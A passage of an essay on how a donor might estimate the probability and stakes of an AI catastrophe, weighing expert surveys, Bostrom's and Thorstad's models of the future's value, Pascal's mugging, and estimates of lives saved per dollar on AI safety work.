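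Waiting a year will not tell the donor who was right. Suppose she gives Christiano's 10 percent and a sceptic's 0.1 percent even chances of being correct. If the year passes without a takeover, as both expected, her confidence in Christiano's figure should fall only from 50 to 47 percent. She would learn more from forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as those of the task lengths METR measures, and pessimists about AI progress have lately done badly on those.

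### How far disagreement should move her

A doubter may feel that when experts disagree she can keep the opinion she came with. The arithmetic is against her. Take the two groups at 20 and 0.12 percent. If she thinks that either is equally likely to have the right figure, her own credence should be the average, about 10 percent. Suppose instead that she gives the worried group only one chance in ten of being right:

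0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%.

In an average weighted by credibility, the sceptics' near-zero probability adds almost nothing to the total. Someone who starts near zero and gives even a little weight to the worried group's view ends up at a few percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent and comes to find the sceptics equally credible falls only to 10 percent.

If she regards both figures as rough estimates from the same evidence, rather than thinking one of them is correct, the geometric mean may be more suitable than this average. It is about 1.5 percent, so the choice of average alone can change her answer by a factor of six or seven.

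The weights matter even more. If she gave every confident person's estimate a weight of 10 percent, a man who announced 99 percent for no reason would raise her own estimate by almost ten points. So she needs a reason before giving weight to anyone's estimate.

Different experts have the relevant knowledge at different steps of the argument. Machine-learning researchers probably know most about whether human-level machines are coming. They are less authoritative on what such machines would do to the world, and many of those in Field's sample hadn't studied that question. The safety researchers in the sample had studied it, but they knew somewhat less about the more technical parts of machine learning.

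A good forecasting record would be better still. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term predictions that 169 specialists and superforecasters had made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, which gives her no reason to prefer either one. The result is also weak evidence about whether anyone can forecast the year 2100.

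She should also ask whether the opinions are independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question that researchers had answered in 2023. The models' median was 10 percent, and nine in ten of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. Kauk warns against reading the models' closer agreement as a consensus. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are plausibly repeating an average of what people have written, and someone who asks a chatbot for its P(doom) may just be getting the survey results back.

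Safety leaders are worth listening to on why the danger might be real, but their median estimate is a poor guide to how likely it is, because people who thought it unlikely mostly went into other work. Selection can also push estimates down, since people who build AI for a living have reasons to think well of it. If a donor can't judge the arguments herself, the broad groups' estimates are probably the best ones for her to use, and they put the danger at roughly 2 to 10 percent this century. She might reasonably go higher if she finds Christiano persuasive. To go far below 1 percent, she would have to think that nearly everyone in these groups had made the same mistake.

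### Whether numbers this rough are any use

A serious objection is that these figures are too unreliable to guide anything, especially public policy. There are no past cases to count, and nobody can test a forecast for 2100 in time to use it. Skilled forecasters disagree by a factor of more than 100 even after weeks of discussion. One of Nielsen's readers thought the only safe range was from one in a billion to one minus one in a billion, which amounts to making no forecast.

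*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the rough numbers by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its engineers warned of a disaster before the launch, though they also had no large trials from which to calculate a probability. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and they have nothing better to use when doing nothing is one of the options.

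That seems right for the donor, who has to choose anyway. A government is in a harder position because it imposes its decision on people who hold the other estimate, and it owes them a better reason than a survey median. Even for the donor, the numbers are good only for coarse decisions. She can use them to judge that the danger is closer to 5 percent than to one in a million, but not to distinguish 4 percent from 8, so an argument that depends on that difference is weak.

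### A minimum instead of a number

In 2010 hardly any of these surveys existed, and Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead debated in the comments at GiveWell whether a donor needed them. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. But he objected to being asked to invest on the strength of stories that had large stakes and no serious evidence behind them. He had no sense of how likely those stories were, except that they seemed very unlikely.

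Beckstead replied that one can be confident that a probability is above some threshold without knowing what it is. He couldn't say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put it at at least 1 in 1,000. So if he would accept a bet on an event with a known probability of 1 in 1,000, he should accept the same bet on copper. He thought the probabilities of many existential risks similarly exceed a threshold such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. If people could reduce such a risk even slightly, he saw no need for an exact figure before acting.

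Karnofsky didn't accept this. He could not comfortably put the probability that the Singularity Institute would succeed above any threshold, and gave as an example a number so small that nobody could write out its decimal places. If he was tempted to go higher, it was only because his brain seemed unable to assign so low a probability to a vague hypothesis. He agreed that someone confident that the probability exceeded 0.01 percent should reach a different conclusion.

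Beckstead and Karnofsky were partly addressing different questions. Beckstead set minimum probabilities for the danger, while Karnofsky refused to accept one for the Institute's success. A person can consistently do both. Beckstead's confidence about copper came from knowing at least that commodity prices sometimes soar. That confidence doesn't carry over to a plan unlike anything people have tried.

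Karnofsky (2014) returned to the subject four years later in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, which attacks the habit of saying "I'm not confident enough to go below one in a million, so it must be at least one in a million". He would not offer anyone million-to-one odds against a flying spaghetti monster behind his head, because he could lose a fortune and gain almost nothing. His refusal shows only that he dislikes the bet, not that he puts the chance at one in a million or more. The habit also breaks the rules of probability, because if a million and one mutually exclusive stories about the future each get at least one in a million, their probabilities add up to more than 1.

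Karnofsky was most bothered by the conclusions people reach when they avoid very low probabilities because they feel unsure. Suppose someone says that a donation could save 10^50 lives, and a donor feels too unsure to put the probability below one in a million. She must then expect the donation to save 10^44 lives, so she has gone from being confused to being nearly certain that it is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky wanted shaky estimates to count for less in the decision, which is different from changing the probability itself. He did not recommend treating a probability as tiny because it is uncertain. Some philosophers would go further and ignore very small probabilities altogether.

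### When the reassuring argument may be wrong

There is a sounder way to get a minimum, and it starts from a feature of very low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The authors of such a report can tell the reader only how likely the catastrophe is *if their argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A now stand for the argument being sound. Then

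p(X) = p(X|A) × p(A) + p(X|not A) × p(not A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may even be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They look for errors in the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. Even simple calculations go wrong. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, although lives depend on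 them. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how far a stated probability can be from the real one. Some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist speaking at a conference in Oxford put the chance of this at less than 10^-40. Nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics. A listener should take the figure to mean that there is no danger if the physics is right, and then ask how sure physicists are that it is right.

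Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated probability is already close to zero, doubt can only push the estimate up, because even if a flaw means the true risk is lower, there is almost no room below the estimate. Doubt pushes estimates close to certainty down for the same reason. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument shrinks the leftover risk, because it is less likely that both arguments have failed.

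Anyone who dismisses the Singularity on the strength of one argument should allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose the donor's friend is 90 percent sure of a philosophical proof that machines can never think, and would put the danger at 5 percent if the proof were wrong. His overall probability should be 0.1 × 5 percent, or 0.5 percent. To get down to one in a million, he would have to be 99.998 percent sure of the proof.

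The correction makes hardly any difference for people who already put the danger at several percent. In Ord and colleagues' example, it might move an estimate from 10 percent to 10.001 percent. The broad groups surveyed in 2026 put the danger well above any threshold that Beckstead proposed, so the old dispute about a minimum is now largely irrelevant to the danger.

They don't help with the other half of the dispute. The donor may well have an argument that a small charity will fail, and that argument may be flawed. But to use the formula, she then needs the probability of success *if the argument is flawed*, and Karnofsky could not set a minimum for that probability.

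## Estimating the stakes, and whether a 1 percent chance of high stakes is enough

A donor who puts the danger at 2 to 10 percent this century still has to estimate how bad the catastrophe would be. If she counts only the people now alive, the loss is about 8 billion lives. If she adds everyone who might be born later, the loss could be a million times larger or 10^42 times larger, depending on which estimate she uses. Philosophers disagree about how far she should trust these larger estimates.

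### People alive today

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set health and safety rules. The economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 per person. If Americans will face this risk once in the next 10 to 20 years, and spending could remove all of it, they should be willing to pay 5 to 10 percent of their income every year until then. For comparison, they gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was around 0.3 percent.

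Jones also modeled the possibility that spending might not remove the risk. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent if nothing is spent on safety, and the catastrophe would come after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

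Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In those runs, the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, changing only one input can also bring the best level of spending to zero: this happens if the risk is 0.1 percent, or if the money is only a fifth as effective.

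Jones's percentages look too high, even on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 at $100,000 per point. The model seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. With the full cost included, the main case wouldn't justify any spending, because it assumes that spending a whole year's national income would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk.

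The $100,000 figure is unaffected, and it gives a simpler test. Spending 1 percent of GDP for a year costs about $850 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't name the right amount but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. He may well be right, but only if there is enough good safety work to spend that much on, and he assumes an answer to that question in his model.

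### Everyone who might come later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the main loss in an existential catastrophe is the future it destroys. He gives three estimates of how large that future could be.

| Possible future | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| 10^16 lives | A billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years |
| 10^34 years of life | People settle the reachable universe, where one star in 1,000 has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years |
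| 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives | Most minds run on computers powered by stars |

With the smallest estimate, 10^16 lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (a 10^-8 change in probability) saves an expected 100 million lives. Bostrom then gives the largest estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right. Even so, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives.

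These are estimates of what is possible, not forecasts. They also assume that a life is usually good, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a person lives or whether they already exist. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised the total to 10^58 lives. A reader of *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from the book, agreed that the future could be huge but was uncomfortable putting a number on it. Digital beings might be almost immortal, or form swarms in which no individual mattered much, and it is unclear how many human lives a swarm would count as.

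Bostrom also makes an assumption unrelated to digital minds. He multiplies the reduction in risk by the whole future, as if people who avoided this catastrophe could count on all of it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, opens a series on inflated estimates with this calculation.

### Why a high risk means a short future

Thorstad's alternative is a model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, sets it out, and a revised version of the paper has the title *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. People enjoy this century's value only if they survive it, the next century's only if they survive both, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

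v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

This comes to 4 centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. If r is 20 percent and f is 10 percent, the risk falls from 20 to 18 percent. In general, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Anyone who does survive it gets this century's value plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which is v + v(1−r)/r, or v/r. So the gain is

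f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk r cancels out. When r is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the people it saves can expect a shorter future, and the two effects exactly balance. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

In Thorstad's model, a 10 percent cut in risk is still worth a billion lives if a century holds roughly 10 billion. Bostrom's method would value the same cut, which is two percentage points, at 2 × 10^14 lives, or 200,000 times as much. The difference matters most for small contributions. Lowering the risk by a trillionth would be worth 10,000 lives on Bostrom's smallest estimate, but only around a hundredth of a life in Thorstad's model, so helping a few people out of poverty might do more good.

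The model is very simple, and Thorstad tries several changes that make it more favorable to Bostrom's argument. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk gains half a century instead of a tenth. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5 centuries. A 10 percent cut in the risk of every future century, far more than any donor could achieve, gains only five-ninths of a century if value stays constant. None of these changes comes close to Bostrom's numbers while the risk stays at 20 percent. In most of these models, greater risk makes safety work less valuable, although people who say that humanity is in great danger often think it makes the work more valuable.

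### If the danger passes

One change that does make an enormous difference is to assume that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, once humanity has learned to handle its new technologies. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If it is true, surviving this century could secure a very long future.

Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, including this one, and let s be the risk per century after they end. The safe period is then worth v(1−s)/s. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

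f × v × [1 − (1−r)^N] + f × r × (1−r)^(N−1) × v(1−s)/s.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed one century's value. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. Suppose again that r = 20 percent and f = 10 percent, and that the danger ends after this century, with the risk falling to one in a million per century. The safe future is then worth almost exactly a million centuries. The cut in risk raises the chance of reaching it by two percentage points, a gain of about 20,000 centuries.

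The gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, the gain is 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his formula and table give 16.) With 50 dangerous centuries, it is a tenth of a century, as in the simple model, because humanity is very unlikely to survive 50 centuries with a 20 percent risk in each. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

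The donor doesn't know whether the time of perils hypothesis is true, so she should weight each model by her credence in it. The table does this for the one-century version, with the simple model as the only alternative.

| Credence that risk falls to one in a million after this century | Contribution from that possibility, in centuries | Total expected gain, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 200 | About 200 |
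| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10^-15 | 0.00000000002 | 0.1 |

At a credence of 1 in 200,000, the optimistic possibility contributes as much as the simple model. It dominates the calculation at credences well above that, and she can ignore it at credences well below. The threshold depends on the other inputs. If the later risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, the safe future would be worth a hundredth as much, and the threshold would be about 1 in 2,000. Lowering the present risk changes the result less. With a present risk of 5 percent, which is closer to what most surveys suggest, a 1 percent credence still gives a gain of 50 centuries.

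### Reasons to expect safety

Thorstad considers three reasons why the risk might fall so far. One is that people may become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. But the government of a united world would care about at most twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's population does now, so unity alone would make safety at most twenty times as important to it. The risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

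Another argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well spends more and more on safety, and under certain conditions the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but he objects that the gravest risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Real societies also tend to neglect public goods whose benefits go mostly to foreigners and to people not yet born.

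The last reason is space settlement, which would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of something that could manage every other risk. He says the subject needs more room than a paper allows. That is reasonable in a paper about existential risk in general, but it leaves out the case most relevant to the Singularity. Bostrom argues that risk would be low in a civilisation that had safely reached the limits of technology. It could have colonies spread too widely for one disaster to reach them all, few dangerous inventions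 left to discover, and superintelligent advisers to foresee trouble.

This is speculative, since it requires machines that people can trust and a peace that lasts for a million centuries. But the donor already assigns a probability of a few percent to a catastrophe in which machines permanently take control from humanity. If she thinks machines could be powerful enough to hold the world in one state forever, it is hard to see why she should assign a probability below 1 in 200,000 to machines using similar power to keep people safe, even if she thinks this much less likely than the catastrophe.

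### Is 1 percent enough?

Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in the 2022 version of his paper, and in the revised version he calls the arguments for it inconclusive. In 2025 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that neither verdict would make the expected stakes low. If a model with low stakes has a 99 percent chance of being right and a model with extremely high stakes has a 1 percent chance, the second still determines the expected value. A critic therefore has to show that every credible high-stakes model has a negligible probability, not just that the stakes are probably low. Chappell allowed one exception, for cases where an equally credible possibility of enormous harm cancels out the enormous benefit.

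The table shows that he is right about the arithmetic. At a credence of 1 percent, the hypothesis is very probably false, yet it accounts for nearly all of the 200 centuries.

Thorstad replied in December 2025 that nobody had earned the 1 percent. The version of the hypothesis that produces very large values combines several strong claims:

- Existential risk is now startlingly high, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century.
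- It will fall within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will stay low, without exception, for a million years or even a billion.

He saw no obvious reason to put the probability of all of this together near 1 percent, 10^-5 or 10^-15. Like Karnofsky, he thought most stories about the future must start with very low probabilities because so many of them compete. A claim should get a higher probability only when someone has argued for it.

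Otherwise, Thorstad thought, the two sides would take turns naming possibilities. He named one in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and another in which a dictator called Carol tortures every living thing. He was willing to give the first a probability below 10^-100. This resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Critics reply that some other god might punish exactly those believers, and that the dispute can only be settled by asking which god is more likely.

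Thorstad also pointed out that supporters of work on existential risk repeatedly answer doubts by appealing to small probabilities. They argue that there is a small chance that the future will be long, a small chance that its population will be vast, and a small chance that the moral theory is right. Each appeal lowers the expected value, because the probabilities multiply. If a gain of 20,000 centuries depends on three independent claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, its expected value is 0.02 centuries, which is less than the tenth of a century that the simple model gives anyway.

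Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and why it is a mistake to calculate the stakes from the most likely model alone. The 1 percent was an illustration for readers who already found the hypothesis credible, and he was not trying to persuade anyone who thought the right probability was negligible. He also denied that Thorstad's starting probabilities were the default that everyone else had to argue against. He found the carols far less credible than a lasting fall in risk.

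A commenter, David Mathers, gave a good reason for treating the two cases differently. People will probably go on not wanting to die in disasters, so they will keep trying to reduce the risk, whereas hardly anyone will ever work towards compulsory carols. Another commenter thought Chappell's exception was too narrow, because many moderately bad outcomes could together offset one very good one, even if none of them was its mirror image. Whether donations to AI safety have such bad outcomes is a separate question.

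Chappell is right about the logic, which the 2022 abstract obscures. Thorstad replied that academic readers know how uncertainty works and can supply their own probabilities, but a reader who took "probably false" at face value would misunderstand what Thorstad had to show. But Chappell's point doesn't establish whether the donor's credence should be 1 percent or 10^-15, and the conclusion depends entirely on that. The argument about the power of machines gives her a reason to keep her credence above 1 in 200,000. It gives her much less reason to settle on exactly 1 percent, and no reason to use a figure of 10^52 lives without a further discount for each added assumption.

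### A risk that keeps falling

One of Chappell's readers thought he had the charge of overconfidence backwards. Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10^-20 seems wildly overconfident compared with someone who gives it 10 percent. But the person who says 10^-20 can give a modest estimate, such as 1 in 1,000, of the chance that humanity dies out in the 50th century if it gets that far. The person who says 10 percent thinks a very long future is quite possible, and so has to allow that this chance may be tiny.

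Chappell suggested that the risk could be 1 in 1,000 in the 50th century and then halve every century. The reader worked out that the risk would then be about 10^-18 by the 100th century, which seemed just as overconfident.

The reader then withdrew the objection, because the risk doesn't have to halve. It can fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is now the number of the century, so that it is around 1 in 100 in the 100th century and 1 in a million in the millionth. This isn't overconfident, because surviving for a million centuries is itself strong evidence that the risk per century is low. The chance of surviving at least N centuries is then roughly proportional to 1/N. The expected length of the future is the sum of these chances over every century, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. So the expected value of the future is infinite even if we never assume an implausibly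 low risk.

The reader may have conceded too much, because this sum grows extremely slowly. Suppose the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 the next, 1 in 7 the one after, and so on, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years (10 million centuries) and everything ends. The expected length of the future is then only about 58 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent adds about 1.5 centuries, which is 15 times the gain in the simple model but not astronomical.

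If the risk falls as 1/N, the stakes are very large only if the future has no end or later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. If the 10-millionth century is worth 10 million times as much as the first, perhaps because people have spread to other stars, the same cut gains about a million centuries. The stakes could also be very large if the risk fell faster than 1/N. So the withdrawn objection was wrong that high stakes always require absurdly low probabilities of extinction, but the correction doesn't establish high stakes unless the donor also makes one of these assumptions.

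### How far ahead anyone can predict

All of this assumes that people can tell which actions today will improve the distant future. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the objection that they can't. Longtermism is the view that people should choose what to do now mainly by its effects on the far future, which Tarsney defines as more than 1,000 years away.

Experts often predict political and economic events badly. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, their accuracy fell towards chance within about five years but stayed somewhat above it. Nobody has a set of forecasts for more than a century ahead that could be checked against what happened. In complex systems such as the weather, a tiny difference at the start can completely change the result, and human societies may behave the same way. Tarsney finds it hard to name people who successfully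 predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries later, except perhaps the founders of some dynasties and family fortunes.

Preventing extinction avoids part of this problem. Tarsney gives four conditions for making a lasting difference. One state of the world has to be better than the alternative, people have to be able to make the better state more likely, the better state has to last, and the worse one would have had to last too. Extinction clearly meets the last condition, because an extinct species stays extinct. A new law or a change in public morals may not, since someone else might have brought it about a few decades later anyway.

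The third condition is much harder to meet. A donor who helps humanity through this century has achieved little in the long run if another catastrophe arrives in the next. One of Chappell's critics gave the extreme example of an intervention that delays extinction by one second. With 10 billion people alive, that adds only 317 years of human life in total, however good the future might have been. So it can be very hard to make a long future more likely, even if one is quite plausible.

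Tarsney tests the objection in two models. In one, humanity spreads through space and the value at stake grows with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. He also allows for uncertainty about which model is right and about the numbers in each. The case for trying to improve the far future still holds for someone who maximises expected value. But on some reasonable views of the world, it holds only because of minuscule chances of astronomical benefits, and a person can reasonably refuse to base her decisions on such chances.

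### Distant people and possible people

The donor might also think that distant benefits matter less just because they are distant. With a pure time discount of 1 percent a year, a life saved 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/23,000 of a life saved today, and all the centuries after this one together count for about 0.6 times as much as this one, even if the risk of extinction is zero. Many philosophers find such discounting hard to defend, because the date of someone's suffering or happiness doesn't seem to change how much it matters. Discounting for the chance that nobody will be there to benefit is much less controversial, and Thorstad's models already include it.

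Population ethics makes an equally large difference. Bostrom's totals depend on the view that creating a person who will have 50 happy years is as good as adding 50 happy years to the life of someone who already exists. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* describes the alternative view that creating happy people has no value, or much less value than improving the lives of existing people. A donor who holds the strictest form of this view can ignore the 10^16 and 10^52 figures, and most of the argument between Thorstad and Chappell. She might still regret the end of everything people have been building together, a loss Bostrom also recognises.

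She would still count the 8 billion people alive today. If the risk of extinction this century is 5 percent, cutting that risk by a tenth would save 40 million lives in expectation, assuming the catastrophe came while all those people were alive. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap and effective enough to be justified by its benefits to present people alone, and his argument about the length of the future is no objection to such work.

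## Estimating the difference one donation makes

Under the donor's invented figures, her $500 had a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive. Several people have tried to estimate this chance from assumptions about actual work on AI safety. Even when they count only people now alive, their results range from 21 expected lives saved per dollar to one per $12,500.

### A high risk is not enough

A cause can be a Pascal's mugging even when the risk of catastrophe is high. Supporters of AI safety sometimes say otherwise, and in 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used a story to show why they are wrong. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a "bajillion", but he says the coin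 will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50 percent. He is right about the chance of hell, but the chance that giving him your wallet would prevent it is still tiny.

His answer is no reason to pay, because the decision depends on the chance that paying prevents hell, which is minute even though the chance of hell is high. Similarly, a donor who accepts Christiano's estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover within a year still doesn't know how her $500 would affect that chance.

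One reader defended the people Thornley was criticising, writing that they usually argue about what governments or whole societies should do, and assume that a serious public effort could lower the risk. Thornley agreed that this is safe to assume about a government, but thought it much too doubtful to leave unstated when the argument is meant to persuade one person.

Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting the catastrophe is high enough to matter, because the outcome is still open and anyone reading him is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will affect it. This argument may show that the chance is better than one in a bajillion, but it doesn't help to choose between one in a million and one in a trillion. A great many other people are just as close to the same few leaders, and influence presumably weakens with each step. The argument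 also concerns what a person could do by talking to people, while the donor wants to know what her money would do.

### A share of a larger effort

Another of Thornley's readers has a better reply to the charge of mugging. In this reader's version of the story, an enormous number of such payments are available, and all of them together are certain to send everyone to heaven. If each person refuses to pay because one payment has a negligible chance of helping, everybody goes to hell, which is ridiculous. So a tiny individual chance is no objection to contributing when the contributions add up to something large. If 10,000 people can together lower the risk by one percentage point, each person lowers it by one in a million on average, and it would be odd for all of them to give up because that number is small.

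But the contributions have to add up. In Thornley's original story they don't, because if the stranger is lying about the coin, he is lying to everyone, and handing over a bajillion wallets would achieve no more than handing over one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute who invented the term "Pascal's mugging", makes a similar distinction. He writes that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, the average extra dollar can change the probability of success only very slightly. He would call the case Pascalian only if the *whole* route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone then used the size of the payoff to cut off discussion of where to spend the next dollar.

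Nick Beckstead used the same idea in the comments at GiveWell when he compared donating to voting in a swing state, where one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. He thought that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would matter more than a good election result, since it would save an expected 70 million living people. He therefore didn't consider it Pascal's mugging to pay for a 1 in 10 million chance of such a cut, which amounts to reducing the risk by 1 in a billion. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that much.

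Beckstead admitted that many people vote while few work on existential risk. He wrote that if that difference matters, the people who worry about existential risk are "possibly being mugged".

The group's size probably doesn't matter in itself, because a small group with a good plan is a better bet than a large group with a hopeless one. A more serious difference is that researchers can estimate a voter's chance of making a difference from polls and earlier elections, but there are no earlier Singularities from which to estimate a donor's. Even if Beckstead is right, reducing the risk by 1 in a billion saves only seven expected lives among the 7 billion people of 2010, in return for a lifetime of donations. That may be enough to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, but it may not be the best use of the money.

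### Eight lives per dollar

At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave a talk about the value of rough calculations and ended it with one of her own. The forum post *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* lists her inputs:

- an 80 percent chance that people will eventually build AI, if nothing else destroys humanity first;
- an 80 percent chance that AI without safeguards would kill everyone;
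- a 40 percent chance that people manage to create safeguards;
- a 30 percent chance that current work is what saves them.

These multiply to 7.7 percent, which Salamon gave as 7. This was the chance that current work would prevent the end of the world. A reporter at the event for The New Atlantis (2009) guessed that it was the chance of the world ending, which on Salamon's inputs was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, without safeguards. Thornley complains about the same mistake, which is easy to make.

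Seven percent of 7 billion people is about 500 million lives. Salamon told the audience that $100 would save something like 800 lives, as would half a day of work. That is eight lives per dollar, which implies that she divided the total by roughly $65 million of work, enough to cover the Institute's yearly budget of around $500,000 for 130 years. Her supporters later pointed out that she was valuing work on the problem in general, not donations to the Institute.

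She warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and guesses, and advised them to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she added that the bargain seemed robust, and that a slower arrival of AI might lower the figure by about a factor of ten. Critics on LessWrong objected more to the word "robust" than to the number. Years later she wrote that the issue seemed more complicated than it had before. Her estimate was lower, though still high, and she wouldn't call any particular calculation robust.

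One extra condition can change the answer a good deal. The forum post gives a 20 percent chance that intelligence is "conceptually clean", meaning a theory could capture it neatly, and a 60 percent chance that it is slow and messy. If the Institute's work helps only in the clean case, the 7 percent falls to 1.4 percent and the eight lives per dollar fall to 1.6.

### A hundred papers

In 2011 a couple of participants at a rationality camp sketched a different model, and one of them posted it on LessWrong. In this model, a single researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, will have the insight that makes AI possible, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Donors therefore reduce the risk by persuading as many researchers as possible, which they do by paying for good papers on safety.

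The post puts the risk at 10 percent. It assumes that 100 good papers would win over 30 percent of researchers, and that a paper costs $100,000, about as much as a graduate student for a year. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10^-9.

Multiplying this by 7 billion people gives 21 lives per dollar. The post says "a little over two", apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

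The writer was suspicious of the result even at two lives per dollar. But he thought the estimate would have to be at least a thousand times too high before the donation stopped being an extraordinarily good deal, and he couldn't find an error that large. With the arithmetic corrected, the estimate would have to be about 84,000 times too high for the donation to do no better than a charity that saves a life for $4,000.

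His readers found several errors that could be large. Yudkowsky objected that caring about safety is easy but building a safe AI is very hard. A researcher convinced by the papers might have to give up a promising design and start again, and might not be good enough to succeed. Another reader pointed out that safety takes time, so a reckless project is more likely to finish first than it would be in a random draw. A third concluded more generally that intelligent people can examine a simple model, miss its flaws, and be off by many orders of magnitude.

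### A lower bound

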